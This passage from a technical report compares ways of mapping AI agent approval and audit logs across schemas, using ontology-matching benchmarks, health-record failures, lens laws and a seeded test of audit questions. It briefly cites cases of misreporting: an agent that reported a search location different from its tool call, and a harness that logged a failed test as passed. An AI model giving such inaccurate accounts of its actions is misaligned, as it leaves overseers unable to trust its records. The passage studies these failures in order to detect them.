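| NCIT and DOID (diseases) | 0.843, 0.893 | 0.932, 0.883 | 0.908 (LogMapBio) |
| OMIM and ORDO (diseases) | 0.834, 0.456 | 0.916, 0.476 | 0.715 (LogMapBio) |
| SNOMED CT and FMA (body) | 0.760, 0.569 | 0.869, 0.561 | 0.790 (BERTMap) |
| SNOMED CT and NCIT (drugs) | 0.932, 0.620 | 0.979, 0.621 | 0.760 (LogMapLLM) |
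| SNOMED CT and NCIT (tumours) | 0.763, 0.772 | 0.821, 0.747 | 0.782 (LogMapLLM) |

The language model raised precision on every task but hardly changed recall, because it can reject bad candidates but is never shown the matches that LogMap failed to propose. Even with simulated users who always answered correctly, LogMap's recall on anatomy stayed at 0.846, though its F-measure rose from 0.880 to 0.912. When a fifth of the answers were wrong, the F-measure was 0.881, almost no improvement. LogMapLLM scored 0.899 on the same task, about what one would expect if less than a tenth of the model's answers were wrong.

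LogMapBio ranked first on average across the Bio-ML tasks without using a language model. It searches for other biomedical vocabularies that can link the two it has to match.

Agent-OM gives language models a larger role. *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) reports its results with GPT-4o, which considered the three closest candidates for each term if they passed a similarity threshold of 0.90. Agent-OM came second on anatomy, with an F-measure of 0.920, but scored only 0.375 on OMIM and ORDO and 0.211 on tumours. It matched terms across languages better than other matchers, and was the first to find any matches between French and Italian archaeological terms.

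These models are old by late 2026. *OntologyAligner* (2026) uses a newer one, gpt-5.6-sol, for the related task of linking phrases in medical texts to ontology terms. The system retrieves 20 candidates for the model to rank. A better model should make fewer mistakes in judging candidates, but in either design it can't choose a term the search didn't retrieve.

A high score on a public task may not carry over to private data. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* describes a 2024 experiment in which Macilenti and colleagues applied a prompting method that had worked on OAEI's tasks to a larger, unpublished set of matches, and it lost most of its accuracy. They attributed the drop to the larger number of candidates and to pairs where one term was broader than the other, on which the method failed.

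Broader and narrower matches are hard for conventional matchers as well. In 2025 OAEI introduced a track for relations beyond equivalence, and the best of the three matchers with results, LogMap, had an F-measure of 0.20. This weakness is serious for approval values because only one of Claude Code's six sources has an equivalent in Codex. A prompt that asks whether two values mean the same thing should therefore get "false" for nearly every pair, and the mapper would not learn which values overlap.

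The reference lists also have faults. Three of the five Bio-ML tasks take their correct answers from the UMLS. If a later edition kept some of the contradictions from 2009, a matcher that avoids them could lose points. *Performance assessment of ontology matching systems for FAIR data* compares UMLS links with those from BioPortal, another collection of biomedical vocabularies. The two sets overlapped by 14% to 57% for the same pairs of vocabularies, so a matcher's score depends heavily on which set the organisers treat as correct.

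### Tests on security vocabularies

The test closest to agent logs concerns computer security. *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies* (Dilworth, Cotovio and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running several matchers on eight pairs of ontologies. Two of the pairs link three security vocabularies: UCO, for cyber investigations; STIX, for sharing threat information; and D3FEND, for defences. These vocabularies describe attacks and countermeasures in general, whereas OCSF is a format for log events.

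Matchers that do well on anatomy ontologies may do badly on cybersecurity ones. Matcha proposed 692 matches between UCO and STIX. It was the only matcher to propose 516 of these, and only about 10% of those 516 were correct. LogMap proposed 131 matches, 43 of which no other matcher proposed, and 84% of those 43 were correct. Matches proposed by at least two matchers were much more reliable, with 91% correct for UCO and STIX and 76% for STIX and D3FEND. Agreement between independent matchers is therefore a useful filter, though most of the people who judged the matches were the researchers themselves.

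Dilworth and colleagues then merged the correct matches into a hand-checked list for each pair of vocabularies and ran a reasoner on the result. With the list for STIX and D3FEND, 70% of all classes became unsatisfiable, compared with 25% for UCO and STIX. The three vocabularies contain only 8, 18 and 8 disjointness rules. A small number of rules can therefore expose a lot of disagreement, probably because some of the rules concern very general classes.

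In the same study, three pairs included JC3IEDM, a NATO vocabulary for sharing military information that has 2,922 classes and no disjointness rules. None of the matchers produced an unsatisfiable class for these pairs. Yet Matcha proposed 776 matches between JC3IEDM and Brick, a vocabulary for buildings, and about 98% of the 662 that no other matcher proposed were wrong. JC3IEDM's lack of disjointness rules may not be the only reason, since Brick has some and many of the matches linked individual items, not classes. But the case shows that a reasoner can fail to detect hundreds of wrong matches.

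OAEI (2026) made these vocabularies a track in its 2026 campaign and published the hand-checked lists in two versions, before and after logical repair. Researchers can use both versions to test whether repair raises or lowers a matcher's score.

### Log schemas with few rules to check

Most telemetry schemas resemble JC3IEDM in this respect. OpenTelemetry, OCSF and the guides to Claude Code and Codex define their fields mainly in prose, with data types and lists of permitted values. Few of these definitions state that two things can't be the same. A reasoner would find no contradiction in OWASP's example, which puts PlannerAgent in the user field, because no rule in OCSF prevents a user from being a program.

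A company can write the missing rules for the few values that matter to its auditors. For approvals, it could start by declaring that people, saved rules and automated reviewers are disjoint. This declaration must apply to approvers rather than approved actions. In Codex, a user and the reviewer model can both approve the same retry, so a rule that no action has two kinds of approval would produce a false contradiction.

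If a similar rule declared Codex's `config` and `automated_reviewer` disjoint, a reasoner would detect the error in a mapping that made Claude Code's `config` equivalent to both. The fix is to label both Codex values as narrower than Claude Code's `config`, as in the previous section's mapping.

The reasoner wouldn't catch the error if a mapper wrote only that `config` in one product is equivalent to `config` in the other, because that statement conflicts with nothing. To expose the error, someone would have to add two rules from the documentation: that Claude Code logs the classifier's decisions under `config`, and that Codex's `config` never covers a decision by a model. Anyone who knows enough to write those rules has already found the mistake, so the benefit comes later, when a vendor or a colleague changes the mapping and the reasoner can apply the same rules again.

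## Which safeguards would have caught which failures

A company that translates agent records can use past failures to decide which precautions to take. Eight safeguards are worth comparing:

- keep the original record and link each translation to it
- label every match that isn't exact
- never fill an unknown value with a default
- stamp each record with the versions of its schema and mapping
- test round trips, by translating records and then translating them back
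- test audit questions on seeded records, which are made-up records with known answers
- keep a second record by another writer
- have a person review the fields where an error could do harm

The first table applies the safeguards to eleven of the failures described so far and one new one. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the new one, in which the coding agent SWE-agent leaves some of the model's replies out of its log.

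"Catches" means the safeguard would have prevented the error or brought it to someone's attention. "Repairs" means it would have let someone correct the records later, or at least work out which ones to distrust. An asterisk marks a judgement about what people would have done or noticed. The other entries follow from how the failure worked or from what people actually did.

| Failure | Keep original | Label matches | No defaults | Stamp versions | Round trip | Seeded test | Second writer | Human review |
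|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. VA sent wrong drug numbers | Repairs | | | | Catches* | Catches* | Catches* | Catches* |
| 2. VA listed stopped drugs as current | Repairs | | Catches* | | | Catches* | | Catches* |
| 3. GP software imported some drug allergies without a warning label | | Catches | | | | Catches* | | Catches* |
| 4. Two cancer forms gave one answer incompatible codes | Repairs | Catches* | | | | Catches* | | Catches* |
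| 5. Claude Code used `config` for both settings and its classifier | | | | | | Catches* | Catches* | |
| 6. Claude Code logged `user_permanent` when only a saved rule matched | | Catches* | | | | Catches* | Catches* | |
| 7. Claude Code logged failed requests as user refusals | | | Catches | Repairs | | Catches* | Catches* | |
| 8. Claude Code logged no decision event in a headless session | | | | | | Catches | Catches* | |
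| 9. Databases can lose prompt text when field names clash | Repairs | | | | Catches | Catches* | | |
| 10. OWASP's examples left out the person behind the agent | Repairs* | | | | | Catches* | | Catches* |
| 11. OWASP's examples recorded reads as "create" | Repairs* | | | | Catches* | Catches* | | Catches* |
| 12. SWE-agent left replies out of its log | | | | | | Catches* | Catches | |

These are the reasons for the entries:

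| Failure | Reasons |
|---|---|
| 1 | Original: the sending system still had the right numbers. Round trip and seeded test: two drugs sent together would have come back as one. Second writer: the pharmacy had its own record of what it dispensed. Review: someone comparing drug names would have seen the difference. |
| 2 | Original: the sending system showed which drugs clinicians had stopped. No defaults: "current" would have become "no later information". Seeded test: a stopped drug would have stayed on the list. Review: a clinician could ask the patient. |
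| 3 | Labels: a labelled drug allergy blocks prescribing. Seeded test: prescribing the drug would have produced no warning. Review: a clinician could ask which drug caused the reaction. |
| 4 | Original: the report keeps the pathologist's choice. Labels: a programmer would know not to swap the codes. Seeded test: a search for breast surgery would have missed some patients. Review: a clinician would recognise the two options as equivalent. |
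| 5 | Seeded test: a rule's approval and the classifier's would have had the same value. Second writer: a log of calls to models could show when the classifier ran. |
| 6 | Labels: the match holds only in interactive sessions. Seeded test: a run with nobody present would have shown human approvals. Second writer: the host application could record whether it showed a prompt. |
| 7 | No defaults: an error would not have become a refusal. Versions: an auditor can find the refusals to distrust. Seeded test: a broken callback would have appeared as a person's refusal. Second writer: the host application's log could contain the error. |
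| 8 | Seeded test: a user found the gap by running one search in both kinds of session. Second writer: messages to the model would show that a call had failed. |
| 9 | Original: it still has the text. Round trip: the text would not have come back. Seeded test: nobody could have found out what the user asked for. |
| 10 | Original: the agent's platform may record who started the session. Seeded test: a search for one person's requests would have missed the agent's work. Review: someone could ask whose request it was. |
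| 11 | Original: the source log should show a read. Round trip: "create" would not have turned back into "read". Seeded test: a search for reads would have missed these. Review: someone could look up the number. |
| 12 | Seeded test: a scripted reply with several tool calls would have vanished. Second writer: the researchers found the gap this way. |

The seeded test has an entry in every row, which makes it look better than it is, because choosing the right test case is easy once someone knows the fault. To catch VA's fault before it was known, a tester would have had to send two mail-order prescriptions together, since a test with one would have passed.

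Keeping the original record helps in six rows, but only for repairing the failure, because people rarely look up an original unless they already doubt the translation. Human review has no entry for Claude Code or SWE-agent because the reviewer would see an ordinary value or nothing. Version stamps have only one entry, but without them a company can't tell which records a bad mapping produced.

### Round trips and the lens laws

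Computer scientists call a pair of translations, one in each direction, a bidirectional transformation. One kind is the lens, which Foster, Greenwald and colleagues, in *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations*, describe for tree-structured data. A lens has two functions. The function get turns a source record s into a simplified view. The function put takes the source and a view v, which someone may have edited, and returns an updated source. *Principles and Practice of Bidirectional* gives two laws for them:

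put(s, get(s)) = s (GetPut)

get(put(s, v)) = v (PutGet)

GetPut means that if nobody edits the view, putting it back leaves the source unchanged. PutGet means that if someone edits the view and puts it back, generating the view again from the source gives the edited version.

A mapping can satisfy both laws and still lose information an auditor needs. Suppose get turns an approval by a person, a saved rule or an automated reviewer into approved=true, and a refusal into approved=false. If the view still agrees with the source, put returns the source unchanged. Otherwise, it writes "person" for true and "refused" for false. This pair satisfies both laws, but only because put receives the original record as well as the view. An auditor who has only the view can't tell who or what approved the action.

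A stricter law removes that help. According to *Towards a Complete Picture of Lens Laws* (2019), a bijective lens has to satisfy PutGet and a law called StrongGetPut. For any two sources s and s′, StrongGetPut requires

put(s, get(s′)) = s′.

Here `put` must rebuild s′ from its view, even though it receives a different source, s. Suppose s records an approval by a person and s′ records an approval by a saved rule. Both records have the same view, `approved=true`, so `put` returns the person's approval instead of the saved rule's, and the mapping fails.

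StrongGetPut demands more than most auditors need, because a mapping that drops milliseconds also fails it. It is more useful to compare answers. Let f be the mapping, h a translation back that can't see the original, and q the audit question. The test is whether

q(h(f(x))) = q(x)

for every record x. If so, f passes the preservation test for q. When f(x) = f(y), h receives the same input for both records, so q(x) = q(h(f(x))) = q(h(f(y))) = q(y). A mapping that drops milliseconds can now pass, since h can fill in zeros without changing who approved the email. In practice a company would test a sample of records, which can reveal a failure but can't prove that there are none.

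A translated record can mislead readers even if it survives the round trip perfectly. Suppose a mapping writes "automated" for a human reviewer and "human" for an automated one, and the reverse mapping swaps them back. Every record returns intact and StrongGetPut holds, but everyone who reads the translation is misinformed about whether the reviewer was a person.

A deliberate swap is contrived, but the breast cancer forms could produce the same result by accident. A program could convert "Operation on breast" to "Not recorded" and back without an error, but someone reading the converted version would think nobody had recorded an operation. If the same person writes the mapping in both directions, a misunderstanding is likely to appear in both and cancel out.

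### A seeded test of the audit questions

A seeded test avoids that problem by comparing the translation with answers that people settled beforehand. It has four steps:

1. Write at least one record for every kind of approval, refusal and missing entry, and agree on the answers to the audit questions.
2. Send the records through the same collector, database and report that real records pass through.
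3. Have someone who sees only the output answer the questions, with "can't tell" as an option.
4. Count the answers that changed, and separate lost answers from wrong ones.

In each of the six records in this constructed run, alvarez asks the document agent to send an email. The test applies the six questions from the beginning to each record: who asked, who approved, whether the approver was a person or a program, what the approval covered, how long it held, and what a person or policy check refused. This gives 36 answers.

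The database stores the actor and an approved field, and records a missing approval as false. A careful reader relies only on what those fields mean, but the report template names the actor as the approver whenever approved=true and treats the approver as a person. The revised mapping adds fields for who or what decided and the kind of decision-maker, and allows an "unknown" outcome.

| Seeded record | Database value | Careful reader | Report template | Careful reader, revised mapping |
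|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez approved this email | true | 4 lost | 2 lost | 2 lost |
| Alvarez approved all emails for the session | true | 4 lost | 2 lost | 2 lost |
| A saved rule allowed it | true | 4 lost | 2 lost, 2 wrong | 2 lost |
| An automated reviewer approved it | true | 4 lost | 2 lost, 2 wrong | 2 lost |
| Chen refused it | false | 1 lost | 1 lost | None |
| The approval entry is missing | false | 5 wrong | 5 wrong | None |
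| **Changed answers, out of 36** | | **22 (5 wrong)** | **18 (9 wrong)** | **8 (0 wrong)** |

The report template gives more correct answers than the careful reader, but it also gives nine wrong answers, compared with the reader's five. Its guess that alvarez approved everything is right for two records. A company that counted only correct answers would choose the more dangerous report.

The missing entry does the most damage, because approved=false gives a definite answer to five of the six questions when the right answer is "unknown". The revised mapping fixes this and also identifies the decision-maker. The remaining eight losses all concern what an approval covered and how long it lasted, so two more fields would prevent them.

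These counts depend on which records the test includes, so they aren't an estimate of the error rate in real logs. The VA case also suggests sending the records both one at a time and in batches. For Claude Code, the company should repeat them in each kind of session.

The seeded test also needs a control, which is a mapping broken on purpose, such as one that always writes "approved". If the test reports no problem with that mapping, the test is faulty. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, used a similar control to check a test of an agent approval service. Shaw configured the database to confirm entries before they were safely on disk, and crashes then lost seven decisions that clients had already received. The test detected the losses, although every hash chain still verified.

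### What a second writer can see

Dai and colleagues' work is the best available test of a second writer for agent logs. In all 16 frameworks they examined, the only writer was the harness, the software that runs an agent's tools. SWE-agent's harness accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply and requests a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies were missing for this or a similar reason from the logs of 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with one vendor's model.

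The researchers kept a separate log, which they call a ledger, of the processes that ran and the messages between the harness and the model. A program checked the ledger against the harness's record, and the record against the ledger. In one set of runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, the program found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records.

People did much worse with the record alone. A panel of volunteers flagged 37% of altered records as altered, along with 10% of clean ones. The model that flagged the most altered records (85%) also flagged 42% of clean ones. Having a person read finished logs is therefore a weak safeguard. Reviewers can do more good by checking the rows of a mapping, because they can look up the answer to a question such as "does `config` include the classifier?" in the documentation.

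A ledger at these two points doesn't record a person's click, so it can't prove that anyone approved an action. To prove approval, the second writer has to be the authorization server or something like it. A harness can also give the model the same false information that it writes in its log, and that information then ends up in the ledger. Dai and colleagues built such a case, in which the harness reported a failed test as passed. The separate record of processes exposed the false report in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

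Independent logs can also catch details that an agent reports wrongly. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reported a search in Montreal when its tool call was for Ashburn. They propose automatically comparing the agent's reports with its tool calls after each session.

Even a complete record of decisions doesn't show which actions were taken. Shaw's service stores each decision before it answers the agent, and over 70 runs with simulated faults, no answered decision was missing from the log. But 287 requests had a decision in the log and got no answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting. A mapping that turned "allowed" into "email sent" would therefore record some emails that were never sent.

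### The minimum fields of an approval record

Several proposals from 2026 describe what an approval record should contain, though none is a finished standard. *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records* (Schrock, 2026) lists eleven documents that leave a place for human authorization without defining what goes in it. Under Schrock's rules, the record must contain the approver's signature or a hash of a separate approval document, and the approval must match the action. A field that only states that a human approved doesn't count as evidence.

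*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) describes one such document, in which the approver signs a hash of the exact action. Schrock works for the company behind this format and so has an interest in its adoption. *AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution* (Pei, 2026) proposes a more general event format that requires a schema version and the kind of actor.

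Together with earlier proposals, they suggest seven fields. The middle column gives their values for tx-19, with the page text invented.

| Field | Value for tx-19 | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | alvarez | *Agent Flight Recorder*; Schrock's binding rules |
| Kind of approver | Person | Pei; Vispute and Kadam |
| What the approver saw | "Send contract.pdf to outside counsel?" | *Agent Flight Recorder* |
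| Exact action | Send email, with recipient and attachment hash | *Agent Flight Recorder*; Schrock's receipts |
| Scope | This recipient and this file | Ojewale and colleagues |
| Time | Approved 10:02:11, with an expiry time | *Agent Flight Recorder*; Schrock's receipts |
| Policy version | P-7, version 3 | *Agent Flight Recorder* |

None of these proposals has a good enough list of the kinds of approver. Pei's eight kinds of actor include human, agent, model and verifier, but not a saved rule. An automated reviewer could reasonably count as an agent, a model or a verifier, so two companies might record the same reviewer differently. Pei also defines an event for a human decision, but leaves it off the list of events a company should keep when it samples.

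Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *Agent Auditing Architecture* that audit systems must treat authorization as a state that changes over time. Withdrawing an approval should therefore create a new record linked to the original approval rather than edit it.

Refusals and missing approvals also need separate treatment. Schrock treats a signed refusal as evidence but says a missing approval proves nothing by itself. To use absence as evidence, someone has to sign a statement of where and when they searched. For the lost hour in the grant log, that statement would record that the log was unavailable.

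### Provenance in PROV and FHIR

Existing provenance standards separate people from programs better than most agent logs do. PROV, a W3C standard for describing where something came from, has three basic types: entities (things), activities, and agents, which can be people, organisations or software. In HL7's FHIR, the Provenance resource describes how a piece of data came to be, and the AuditEvent resource is an entry in a security log.

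| Fact about tx-19 | PROV | FHIR Provenance | FHIR AuditEvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program sent the email | Activity linked to a software agent | Agent entry that points to a device | Agent entry that points to a device |
| It acted for alvarez | "Acted on behalf of" link | "On behalf of" field | Second agent entry, marked as the requestor |
| Alvarez approved it | Separate activity that produced the grant | Agent entry with a role such as "verifier" | No dedicated approval field |
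| Who wrote the record | Provenance of the record itself | Usually the application that made the change | Field for the reporting system |

PROV is the best fit for recording an approval. A mapper can describe alvarez's approval as one activity and the email as another, and link them through grant g-5531. This distinguishes the approver from the user the AI agent worked for. But PROV doesn't require a mapper to state whether a PROV agent is a person, and it has no standard term for "approved", so companies would still have to agree on how to use PROV.

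In FHIR, the application that changes the data normally prepares the Provenance record, and the system that receives the request creates the AuditEvent, so an auditor can compare records from two different writers. In release 5, both resources have a field called `authorization`, which holds the purpose of an action, such as treatment, rather than someone's permission. A mapper who copied grant g-5531 there because the names matched would record a permission as a purpose.

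### Privacy, storage and cost

The safeguards that take the least effort are mostly decisions about the schema. A version stamp takes a few bytes. Writing "unknown" instead of a default takes almost no extra storage, although reports will look less complete and staff may have to follow up the gaps. Labels take minutes per match. A round-trip test requires a reverse mapping, which a company may not otherwise want. A seeded test could take a few hours to set up and must run again after every relevant release, but its made-up records don't expose anyone's private data.

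Keeping originals and second records takes more storage and processing time, and those records contain more sensitive material. *Agent Flight Recorder* added 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds per event in tests on synthetic workloads. Its design encrypts each event's content separately, so a company can give an auditor the keys to three events in a batch of 1,000 without revealing the rest. An auditor who gets the key for the whole batch, however, can read every event in it.

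Dai and colleagues' ledger needed at least 1.08 times the storage of the records it checked, but it used 2.78 times because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version. Recording before acting also takes time. In Shaw's tests on one laptop, writing the entry took about 45% of the server's time per decision, and one customer could sustain about 58 decisions a second. That is enough for approving emails but could be too slow for a large group of agents that must request a decision on every tool call. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a second writer for consequential actions and keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs.

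Pei warns that hashing doesn't always hide the content. Anyone with a staff list can hash every address on it and look for a match. An example in *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an early version of Schrock's format, replaces a bank account number with a hash. The draft also allows salted hashes, which include extra data to make guessing harder. A record can also refer to a separate approval document that contains the person's name. Under Schrock's rules, the company may withhold that document, but the approval doesn't count until an auditor can check it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends setting access and retention periods by role, so that engineers who debug an agent don't need to see everything an auditor can.

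Human review costs the most to run, as the VA's hand checks of prescriptions showed. A company should probably reserve it for changes to approval mappings and for records that an automatic comparison flags.

### How far the health comparison holds

Four of the twelve failures come from health records, where the SNOMED CT and LOINC vocabularies have had permanent curators for more than twenty years and governments certify record systems. Agent schemas have no permanent curators or government certification, and they change faster. Codex and Claude Code have both changed how they log approval decisions, so even a careful mapping of either product's logs could be out of date before an annual audit.

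Certification may matter less than it appears to. Passing the official validator was a poor guide to the quality of the summaries that D'Amore and colleagues studied. A certificate for agent logs could fail in the same way if it covered only their format.

The writer's incentives are a bigger difference. A hospital needs the right drug in its records to treat the patient, and most of the health failures were accidents that benefited nobody. A company accused of letting its agent act without permission may benefit from a vague log that it wrote itself. Hospitals face lawsuits too, so the contrast isn't absolute, but the health cases provide little evidence about deliberate omissions. This is the main reason to give a second writer more weight for agents than the health failures alone would justify.

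Errors in agent audit records are also harder to correct than errors in medical records. A doctor can check an allergy again by asking the patient or ordering a test, but an approval is a past event, and an approver who answered hundreds of prompts may not remember it. The GP2GP block works because a clinician is present when the software refuses to prescribe, whereas the agent has usually sent the email by the time an auditor finds an unclear approval.

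Approval fields in agent records have only a handful of values, and a developer can produce each one in a test session without putting a patient at risk. Testing them all is therefore realistic, whereas nobody could test every term in SNOMED CT. The error rates from health records, however, are no guide to how often a collector misreports who approved an email.
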